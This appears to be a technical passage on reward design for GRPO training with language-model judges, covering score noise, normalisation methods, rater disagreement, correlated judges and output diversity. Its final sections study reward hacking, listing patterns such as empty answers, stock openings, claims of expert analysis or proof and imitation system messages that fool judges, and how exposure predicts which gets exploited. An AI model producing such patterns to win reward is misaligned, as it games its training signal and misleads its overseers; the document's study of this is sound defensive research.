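Dividing by a positive number can't turn a positive advantage into a negative one, but noise in the scores can. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often the sign is right when the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. They consider a response one standard deviation from the group's mean. For a response whose true score differs from the mean by $\Delta$, the same reasoning gives

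$$P(\text{correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\tau\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the scores in the two groups above are the true ones and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. In the widely spread group, the best response almost always gets a positive advantage. In the closely spaced group, it does so only 59% of the time. Averaging nine independent judgments per response would raise this to about 76%, but it would take nine times as much grading and wouldn't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

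The division makes these mistakes more harmful. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Developers can skip the division, or discard groups whose rewards vary very little, as RLPR does. Both remedies also reduce what the policy learns from small differences that are real.

Noise on this scale is realistic for demanding tasks. Zheng and colleagues reworded travel plans without changing their content and had three language models score each version. For medium- and high-quality plans that had to suit eight people, the scores had a standard deviation of about one point on a ten-point scale. Part of this variation arose because a judge giving one overall score can weigh the travellers' needs differently each time. But when the judge stated its weights, changes in them explained only 2% to 7% of the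 variation in scores, so fixing the weights in advance would leave most of the noise in place.

### Should the least bad failure get a positive advantage?

A group's mean reward can be low enough for a bad response to beat it. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object that GRPO then reinforces failures. In one early training batch, 18% of responses had failed but received a positive advantage. Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, raises the baseline to a minimum standard of correctness:

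$$b=\max(R_{\min},\,\bar R).$$

If four responses score −2, −2, −1 and −2, their mean is −1.75, so GRPO gives the third response an advantage of +0.75 before any division. With CoRPO and a minimum baseline of zero, the advantages are −2, −2, −1 and −2, so the update discourages all four responses. Once the group's mean rises above the minimum, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares good responses with one another.

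Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct. The model rated both solutions and received a reward of 1 or 0.5, depending on the margin, if it rated the correct one higher, and −1 or −2 if it did not. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
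| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better, but one of the two gains is only 0.2 points. CoRPO also learned hard coding problems more slowly. Halfway through training, it had solved 75.6% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, though the two were nearly equal by the end.

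The objection is also weaker than it seems. On a prompt where the group's mean always stays below the minimum, CoRPO's baseline is constant, so its average update without the division points in the same direction as GRPO's, as with the fixed baseline discussed earlier. The response with −1 still becomes more likely relative to those with −2, because the update pushes against it less. On prompts where only some groups reach the minimum, the average directions differ, but the difference shrinks as groups get larger. CoRPO mainly changes the size and noise of individual updates. A developer who sees no value in a less serious failure would need to give all failures the same reward.

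An all-or-nothing reward would often throw away useful information. An answer that warns about a drug combination's effect on blood pressure but omits its effect on the kidneys is better than one that calls the combination perfectly safe, even if both fail a strict medical standard. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that GRPO rewards should keep partial credit and differ whenever responses differ in quality. Partial credit also helped start training in the earlier experiment with programs that passed only some of their tests.

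Partial credit is most useful when the improvements it rewards eventually lead to success. Passing more tests usually brings a program closer to passing all of them, but Wang's agents could predict their surroundings perfectly without completing a task. Garg and colleagues limit CoRPO to tasks where correctness is objective and the scores are poorly calibrated. A short story has no point at which it becomes correct, so any minimum score would be a matter of taste.

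### Normalising each criterion separately

The weights in a rubric don't fully determine how much each criterion affects training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for good and bad responses may be larger on some criteria than on others. If the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion counts four times as much even with equal weights. Converting each score to yes or no removes the imbalance but creates more ties.

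Ichihara et al. (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, it favours the one that varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more and penalised difficult Japanese words, so the model eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese.

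One method normalises each reward within a group of sampled answers before adding the results. A language model judge preferred translations from the policy trained this way to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for translations from the policy trained with GRPO. Giving the rewards equal influence helped here because readability, the less important reward, had varied more and dominated the total. If accuracy had varied more, the same method would have weakened the more important reward.

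Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea and then rescale the combined advantages across the whole training batch. Their main example has two responses and two yes-or-no criteria. The first response meets neither, and the second meets one or both. The table leaves out the final rescaling and uses the same standard deviation as the earlier examples, so its numbers are larger than the paper's 0.71 and 1.41.

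| Criteria met by the second response | Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0, 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Both | 0, 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

GDPO gives a larger update when the second response is better in two ways than when it is better in only one. It also gives a criterion with a small weight a small effect when only that criterion differs. If the ibuprofen answers differ only in whether they meet the word limit, the advantages before rescaling are a fifth as large as when they differ only in the kidney warning. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also preserve both differences.

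Liu, Dong and colleagues also count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and take a higher count to mean a more informative signal. But two responses with equal totals may deserve equal advantages, since the developer chose the weights. In one example, they wrongly say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the normalised scores on the two criteria are exact opposites, so every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

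Separate normalisation is equivalent to a weighted sum with new weights for every group:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k),$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is response $i$'s score on criterion $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that criterion's scores in the group. The less a criterion varies, the more each difference counts. For yes-or-no criteria in a group of eight, one that a single response meets gets 1.5 times the effective weight of one that half the responses meet. In a group of 64, the ratio is four. This can help a policy learn a criterion that it rarely meets, but it also gives extra weight to a rare mistake by the judge.

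Finely graded scores have no such limit. Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 for their kidney warnings and 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 for clarity, and the differences in clarity are only noise. With equal weights, GRPO's advantages follow the kidney scores almost exactly. If each criterion is normalised separately, the two sets of advantages cancel, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

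### What the GDPO experiments show

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its outputs had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but its outputs never had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format may have counted for too little without the division. Removing the division therefore isn't always safe when rewards have different scales.

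In mathematics, the policy received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% after training with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Before this training, it scored 55.4% with much longer answers. The two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other on the other four mathematics tests. In coding, where training used three rewards, the model trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers than the one trained with GRPO, but passed about the same share of tests.

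In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) scored image captions for accuracy, completeness and language on finely graded scales, and normalised each score separately. They report better results than with GRPO. They also gave the language reward only to captions of roughly the same length as a reference, so the policy couldn't earn it with a fluent caption that was far too short or too long.

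Liu, Dong and colleagues found that changing weights was an unreliable way to set priorities. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the mathematics answers ran too long. Shortening an answer was much easier for the policy than solving a harder problem, so it learned to be brief first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The examination score rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, although more answers exceeded the limit.

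*What Broke & Why* similarly recommends making the reward depend on correctness once a policy has learned to exploit a combination of several rewards. It also describes GDPO's separate normalisation as an idea that failed. A result by Ichihara and colleagues implies that separate normalisation can weaken the signal for correctness when there are many rewards. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, so with ten rewards correctness would have a correlation of 0.32.

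## Whose judgment counts when quality is subjective?

A rubric's weights combine one grader's verdicts on several criteria. A second grader may judge the same answer differently, so the developer also has to decide whose verdicts to use. The best choice depends on why the graders disagree.

When two graders disagree, one of them may have made an error, such as overlooking the sentence in which an ibuprofen answer warns about the kidneys. The criterion may also be ambiguous. "Warns about the kidneys" leaves it unclear whether a passing mention is enough, so two careful doctors could apply it differently. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) describes this problem with story structure, where annotators disagreed about whether a story began in a stable situation or a disrupted one and fell back on their own assumptions. Or the graders may want different things. One reader may love a tragic ending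 that another finds depressing, and neither is mistaken.

Averaging works well for errors. If they are independent, the average of $n$ ratings has $1/n$ of the error variance of a single rating. Averaging helps less when the criterion is ambiguous, because it mixes answers to two different questions. Rewriting the criterion would be better. When raters differ in taste, averaging can favour a response that was nobody's first choice. Suppose two readers score three stories out of 10.

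| Story | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | 9 | 3 | 6 | −0.71 |
| Comedy | 3 | 9 | 6 | −0.71 |
| A bit of both | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | +1.41 |

If the group contained only the tragedy and the comedy, both would have an average score of 6 and the policy would learn nothing, even though each reader strongly prefers one of them. With the third story in the group, the policy learns to write that story, which is neither reader's favourite. This compromise makes sense if both readers have to read the same story, but not if each could have a different one.

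### How often people agree

Two people who guess will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works with more than two raters.

HealthBench includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians decided whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians voting "met" at random 77% of the time would split on 35% of cases. Comparing the two split rates gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, a little below 0.4.

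Few of these splits arise because some physicians are stricter than others. Physician identity explains only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explains 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement over particular cases, but it also includes differences between good and bad responses, on which physicians agree. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement is error, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a breast biopsy study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

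Missing information seems to be an important cause of disagreement among physicians. They split on 28.0% of cases where the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split on 13.4% of cases where only the medical knowledge was uncertain, perhaps because they agreed that the answer should admit the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing information modest because it explains about 3% of the variance. But if supplying the information lowered the split rate in those cases to that of the others, the overall split rate in this part of the data would fall by almost a third, from 19% to 13%.

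Professionals agreed more often in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Two experts graded the same responses on a sample of 101 tasks, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.589. Agreement may have been higher than in HealthBench because PRBench's experts wrote criteria for each task and had to make them objective and self-contained, while HealthBench's physicians applied 34 general criteria to thousands of different conversations.

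For creative writing, agreement depends on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked people to compare short passages by trained writers and AI models, all imitating famous authors. On writing quality, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing agreed moderately (kappa 0.41), while 516 other college-educated readers barely agreed (0.08). The two groups also had opposite preferences. The reported odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, mean that the trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Pooling equal numbers of each would give 42%, which would hide this difference.

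This looks like a real difference in taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports that view, since it modelled each reader's preferences separately and found two clusters that largely matched expertise. But the difference isn't fixed. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the AI on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, at 58% and 70%.

Agreement also falls when the stories are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of stories by recent models on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Alpha averaged 0.070, and any two readers agreed 53.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The paper attributes this to differing priorities, because for six of the seven readers, overall choices fairly closely followed their own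 verdicts on at least one of the five qualities. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reader with no real preference who was forced to choose could pick a story arbitrarily and then answer the other questions to match.

### Judges and people on the same footing

Comparing a judge with people's majority vote can easily make it look more reliable than they are. Suppose three readers and a judge each match the prevailing opinion 80% of the time, independently. Any two readers then agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the readers' majority 74% of the time, although it is no better than any of them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 91.6% agreement between people and 89.9% between the judge and their combined verdict, and gives this warning about its own figures.

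A fair comparison scores the judge against individual people, in the same way that people are scored against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) makes this comparison for HealthBench using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) makes it for verdicts on predictions of how a story will continue.

| Task | Measure | Person with person | Judge with person |
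|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench criteria | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| PRBench criteria | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 (GPT-4.1), 0.535 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Story predictions | Kappa | 0.395 | 0.257 |
| Better of two similar stories | Raw agreement | 51.9% | 54% to 57% |

On professional criteria, good model judges agree with an expert about as often as another expert does, but two such judges may give very different scores. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, has a macro F1 of 0.709, close to Gemma's. Yet *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma scored the same model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions.

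The last row shows a more serious limit of agreement figures. The judge in the story experiment preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. Because the judge almost always made the same choice, it must have agreed with individual readers' overall choices between 54% and 57% of the time, slightly more often than readers agreed with one another (51.9%). When readers are divided, a judge that nearly always prefers the same model can therefore agree with them as often as they agree with one another. In training, the readers' differences would partly cancel out, but the judge would push nearly every update in the same direction.

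### Why nine judges can count as two

Using several judges helps only as far as their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli recorded each judge's errors as ones and its correct answers as zeros, then calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391. For $k$ judges, the effective number of independent votes is

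$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

The formula compares the variance of the judges' average error with the variance expected from independent judges. However many judges a developer adds, the result can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. On preference comparisons, which are closer to reward grading, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes.

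A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlation, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

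Some of these "errors" are defensible, because the 100 people often disagreed among themselves. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. By the same measure, ten human votes were worth between four and six. Kohli tested classification and pairwise choices, so the correlation could differ for scores on long answers.

In the earlier example with closely spaced rewards, averaging nine independent judgments raised the chance of giving the best response a positive advantage from 59% to 76%, but with 2.18 effective votes the chance would be only 63%. Averaging also doesn't reduce a preference that all the judges share. An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* notes that its five judge configurations agreed with each other far more than the readers did, so their consistency didn't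 reveal the bias.

### Estimating what each person wants, and weighing it

Sometimes one response has to serve several people, as when a group travels together. Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge giving such a plan one overall score both estimates how well the plan suits each traveller and decides how much each traveller counts. A better judge can improve the estimates, but the weights are a value judgment. The reward is then a weighted sum, as with a rubric, but over people instead of criteria. Rewording a plan can also change its overall score. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10.

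The DecompR method scores the plan for each traveller separately and fixes the travellers' weights before the judge sees any plan. Travellers whose requirements are harder to satisfy get more weight. In the paper's example, traveller A has four firm requirements, B has none and C has two, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The first plan below comes from the paper, and the other two are added for comparison.

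| Plan | A | B | C | Average | DecompR weights | Worst-off traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.72** | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | **0.65** |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.77** | 0.30 |

The three rules use the same estimates but pick different plans. The average accepts a poor trip for A because B and C enjoy theirs. It also requires scores to be comparable across travellers, since someone who uses the whole scale has more influence than someone who rates everything between 0.6 and 0.8. DecompR's weights protect A but can neglect B, and they give travellers a reason to exaggerate their requirements.

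Rewarding only the worst-off traveller's score prevents this neglect, but then a tiny gain for that person outweighs any loss to the others, as long as they remain better off than the worst-off traveller. The reward also depends on a single estimate, so one mistake by the judge can determine it.

Zheng and colleagues compared four rewards for training a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO: a direct overall score, a general rubric, a checklist and DecompR. All four raised the travellers' overall satisfaction, from 6.17 before training to between 6.28 and 7.07, with DecompR the highest. DecompR also raised the fairness score from 48.1 to 49.8, while the other three lowered it to between 46.2 and 46.6. The experiment can't show that DecompR's weights caused its better results, because DecompR also scored each traveller separately and checked some facts with tools, and the researchers didn't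 train a version with equal weights.

When each user can get a different response, the reward can depend on the user, so one reader can get a tragedy and another a comedy. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) built models to suit different personas. The librarian's model won 54 of 55 comparisons with outputs of similar length when the judge played a librarian, but only 5 of 49 when the judge played a literary reader. The judges were models playing roles, so the result shows that such rewards can produce distinct styles, but not that real librarians would like the output.

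A user-conditioned reward needs information about each user and gives up a common standard. *PREFINE* (2025), which generates personalised stories using a rubric for each user, couldn't measure agreement between raters because no two people graded the same story. Personalisation also must not extend to matters of fact, because a patient's preference for reassurance doesn't change the risks of ibuprofen.

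### How a single judge narrows the range of responses

Training on a single score can make a policy produce almost only the kind of response that a slight majority prefers. Suppose a policy writes tragedies and comedies equally often, and 55% of readers prefer the tragedies. A Bradley-Terry reward model with its scale fixed at 1 learns to score tragedies $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2, higher than comedies. Suppose training then multiplies each story's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the story's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. With $\beta=1$, 55% of the policy's stories are tragedies, the same as the share of readers who prefer them. With $\beta=0.05$, 98% are tragedies, and with no penalty the policy eventually writes only tragedies.

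*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared the variety of models' responses before and after post-training. Averaged over 15 tasks, base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave the most varied responses. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model were less varied, and fully trained models were the least varied. The fully trained models also wrote better responses, with win rates of 83% to 95% on two news summarisation tasks, compared with 26% to 48% for the base model.

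Reinforcement learning alone sometimes reduced variety only slightly. A model trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one trained with rewards for code kept 88%. The paper concludes that more specific rewards reduce variety more. However, these models were not rewarded for creative writing and wrote stories no better than the base model, so the comparison provides little evidence about how training with a story judge would affect variety. Results from the full training process also can't show how much variety a single judge or reward model removes, because imitation and other stages also change the model.

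One remedy is to restore variety before reinforcement learning. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to give more varied responses and then trained it with GRPO on mathematics. The resulting model scored 4% higher on competition problems than a model trained without the extra step. More varied attempts give GRPO more to compare, but mathematics scores don't measure whether a model's stories would stay varied if it were trained on a story judge's scores.

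Another remedy is to reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies a response's quality score by a measure of how much its meaning differs from the rest of the group. Suppose three of four stories share a plot and score 0.8 for quality, while the fourth has its own plot and scores 0.7. If the multiplier is the share of the other stories that have a different plot, the three similar stories each get a reward of 0.27 and the fourth gets 0.7. An unusual but worthless story gets no reward under this method, whereas a separate bonus for variety would still reward it. But with this multiplier, the fourth story would come out ahead even with a quality score of 0.3, so the developer has to limit how much variety counts. The judge also still sets the quality score, so if it scores every comedy near zero, the policy will learn to vary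 its stories only within other genres.

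## How do models learn to exploit the judge that rewards them?

A policy can begin to exploit a judge only if it sometimes produces a flawed pattern, the judge accepts that pattern, and the update makes it more common. For example, a judge's bias toward self-praise does no harm in training if the policy never praises itself. Once the pattern becomes more common, the judge rewards it more often, which makes it more common still. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without an improvement in quality.

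### How a rare flaw spreads

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers to the ibuprofen question contain no advice, only a claim that the answer is accurate and complete. The judge accepts 60% of these empty answers and 20% of all answers. The earlier formula for the average advantage of good and bad responses also applies to a single pattern. If the judge accepts the pattern at a rate $a$ and all responses at a rate $q$, the pattern's average advantage is $(a-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Here that is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4, or +1, so the empty answers become more common, which raises $q$. Once nearly every response is empty, $q$ is close to 0.6 and the pattern has almost no advantage. This can happen even if the policy has no internal representation of the judge and isn't trying to deceive it.

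A policy can't learn to exploit a pattern that the judge wrongly rewards if it never produces that pattern. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" ruined two base models, but an instruction-tuned model never wrote the word during training and learned about as well as with a perfect checker.

Some exploits replace the answer with something else, such as an empty response, a stock opening with nothing after it, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock opening. In another experiment they cite, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

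Other exploits are harder to notice because they accompany a real answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists self-praise, a flattering tone and excess length among the failures of earlier rubric-trained systems. Length is easier to exploit when longer answers always score higher, as with the reward model that led to 710-word answers, than when only a narrow range of lengths earns the reward. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response within a certain range of lengths, training slowed in most runs but didn't stall. The most harmful range was around 300 tokens, roughly the length that responses reached under a perfect checker anyway.

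### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have a dozen weaknesses, and testing it on flawed answers reveals only which ones it accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose also measuring how often the starting policy produces each pattern. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

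Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in their experiments), and propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per step at the start of training. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference. They looked for 14 patterns of flawed response but found only 19 cases in 174,760 responses, so they planted the patterns in a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They made three starting policies, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4% for the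 third. Varying the shares in this way separates how often the policy produces a pattern from how often a judge accepts it.

They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Four judges each graded runs on hard and easy prompts from all three starting policies, for 24 runs. The other three, held back to test whether the predictions carried over, graded nine runs on hard prompts. The last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

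Models exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither. The three unplanted runs showed no exploitation.

The evidence that both factors matter is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Giving propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the false-positive rate (on a logarithmic scale) would also have ranked all 12 winners first. The false-positive rate alone also did well at the easier task of distinguishing exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In pairs containing one of each, drawn from the 24 runs with the first four judges, it ranked the exploited pattern higher 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.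 Both figures are higher because the judges almost never accepted many of the patterns.

Lyu and colleagues tested the product more directly in six additional runs. They planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge was more likely to accept the other. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
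|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Empty answer | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Stock opening | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. It also started within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand, though always in the first half of that range. They had estimated the range from the main runs, where the step at which a pattern started was roughly 280 divided by its exposure.

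### Why the first exploit may not be the last

In the second pair in the table, the stock opening overtook the empty answer with only a third of the exposure. Under the average-advantage formula, an empty answer loses its advantage once most responses are empty answers, because the judge then accepts about 69% of the group. A stock opening still has an advantage because the judge accepts it 86% of the time. In all six runs where a second pattern emerged later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure predicts where exploitation starts, but a rare pattern with a very high false-positive rate can still take over if the policy keeps producing it.

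Blocking one pattern doesn't help much either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of them they blocked the pattern that had won before, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. In the other two they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the original winner won again. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting policy's responses 26% of the time, so the pattern was common enough but had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer.

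### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The hard prompts were problems the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy prompts were problems it had solved five to seven times. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, 7 showed exploitation on the hard prompts alone and none on the easy ones. Some patterns on easy prompts had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread.

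The judges accepted the flawed patterns at the same overall rate, 14.7%, on hard and easy prompts. But early in training, the three exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard prompts and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard prompt was therefore often one of very few rewarded responses in its group, which gave it an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, about 2.6 times the 0.7 to 0.8 it got on an easy prompt.

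That ratio understates the difference because it leaves out the times when the judge rejects the exploit. A pattern that passes 61% of the time has an average advantage of about +1 if the judge accepts 21% of all responses. If the judge accepts 64%, the average is slightly negative, and training makes the pattern rarer. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in their formula with this average advantage, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, mostly because of the easy prompts.

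Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't solve the problem. By their calculation, an accepted exploit would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard prompts and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, which could explain part of the result, but the judges' acceptance rates differed in the same way within a single source.

The same reasoning suggests that strict grading of open-ended answers is risky. If only one honest answer in sixteen meets every criterion, a phrase that gets a poor answer past the judge a fifth of the time earns the reward about three times as often as an honest answer does. Partial credit for honest answers would shrink this gap.

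### What an audit before training can and can't find

Measuring propensity took 4,000 responses per starting policy and set of prompts, about 5% of the number generated in one training run. On hard prompts, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 13 main runs where some pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the 8 where every pattern was below that level. A developer could therefore run such an audit with little extra sampling and fix or replace the judge before training starts.

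The threshold itself won't transfer to other settings. It comes from one small policy, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers had planted, and the 12 exploited runs started from only three policies. Without planting, the policy produced flawed patterns in about 0.01% of responses, which would give an exposure below 0.03. Even at that rate, a run as long as DeepSeek's would contain nearly 600 flawed responses, and exploitation in the main runs began after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Such infrequent rewards may not have the same cumulative effect, since planted patterns that the judge rejected became rarer during training, but three short runs without exploitation don't rule it out in longer ones.

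An audit also covers only the patterns that someone thought to look for. Every question in these experiments had a reference answer, so an empty response was clearly wrong and a program could detect it. Nobody has shown that exposure predicts which subtle fault a policy will exploit in medical advice or fiction, where a flawed response may also contain a reasonable answer.

### Do better judges help?

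A more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned for checking answers. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it had also raised the rate at which the judge accepted one kind of empty answer from 13% to 63%. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

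Larger judges were not always more reliable either. A 35-billion-parameter judge rejected nearly every flawed pattern but accepted an empty answer on 85% of problems. xVerify has 0.5 billion parameters and outputs a verdict without reasoning. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs.

Developers can also train a judge on the patterns that fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which this cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few runs with very high counts had accounted for much of the original average. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original ones. But a new search found patterns that the retrained judges still accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. On prompts where honest answers pass less often than such a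 pattern, the pattern would still have a positive advantage.

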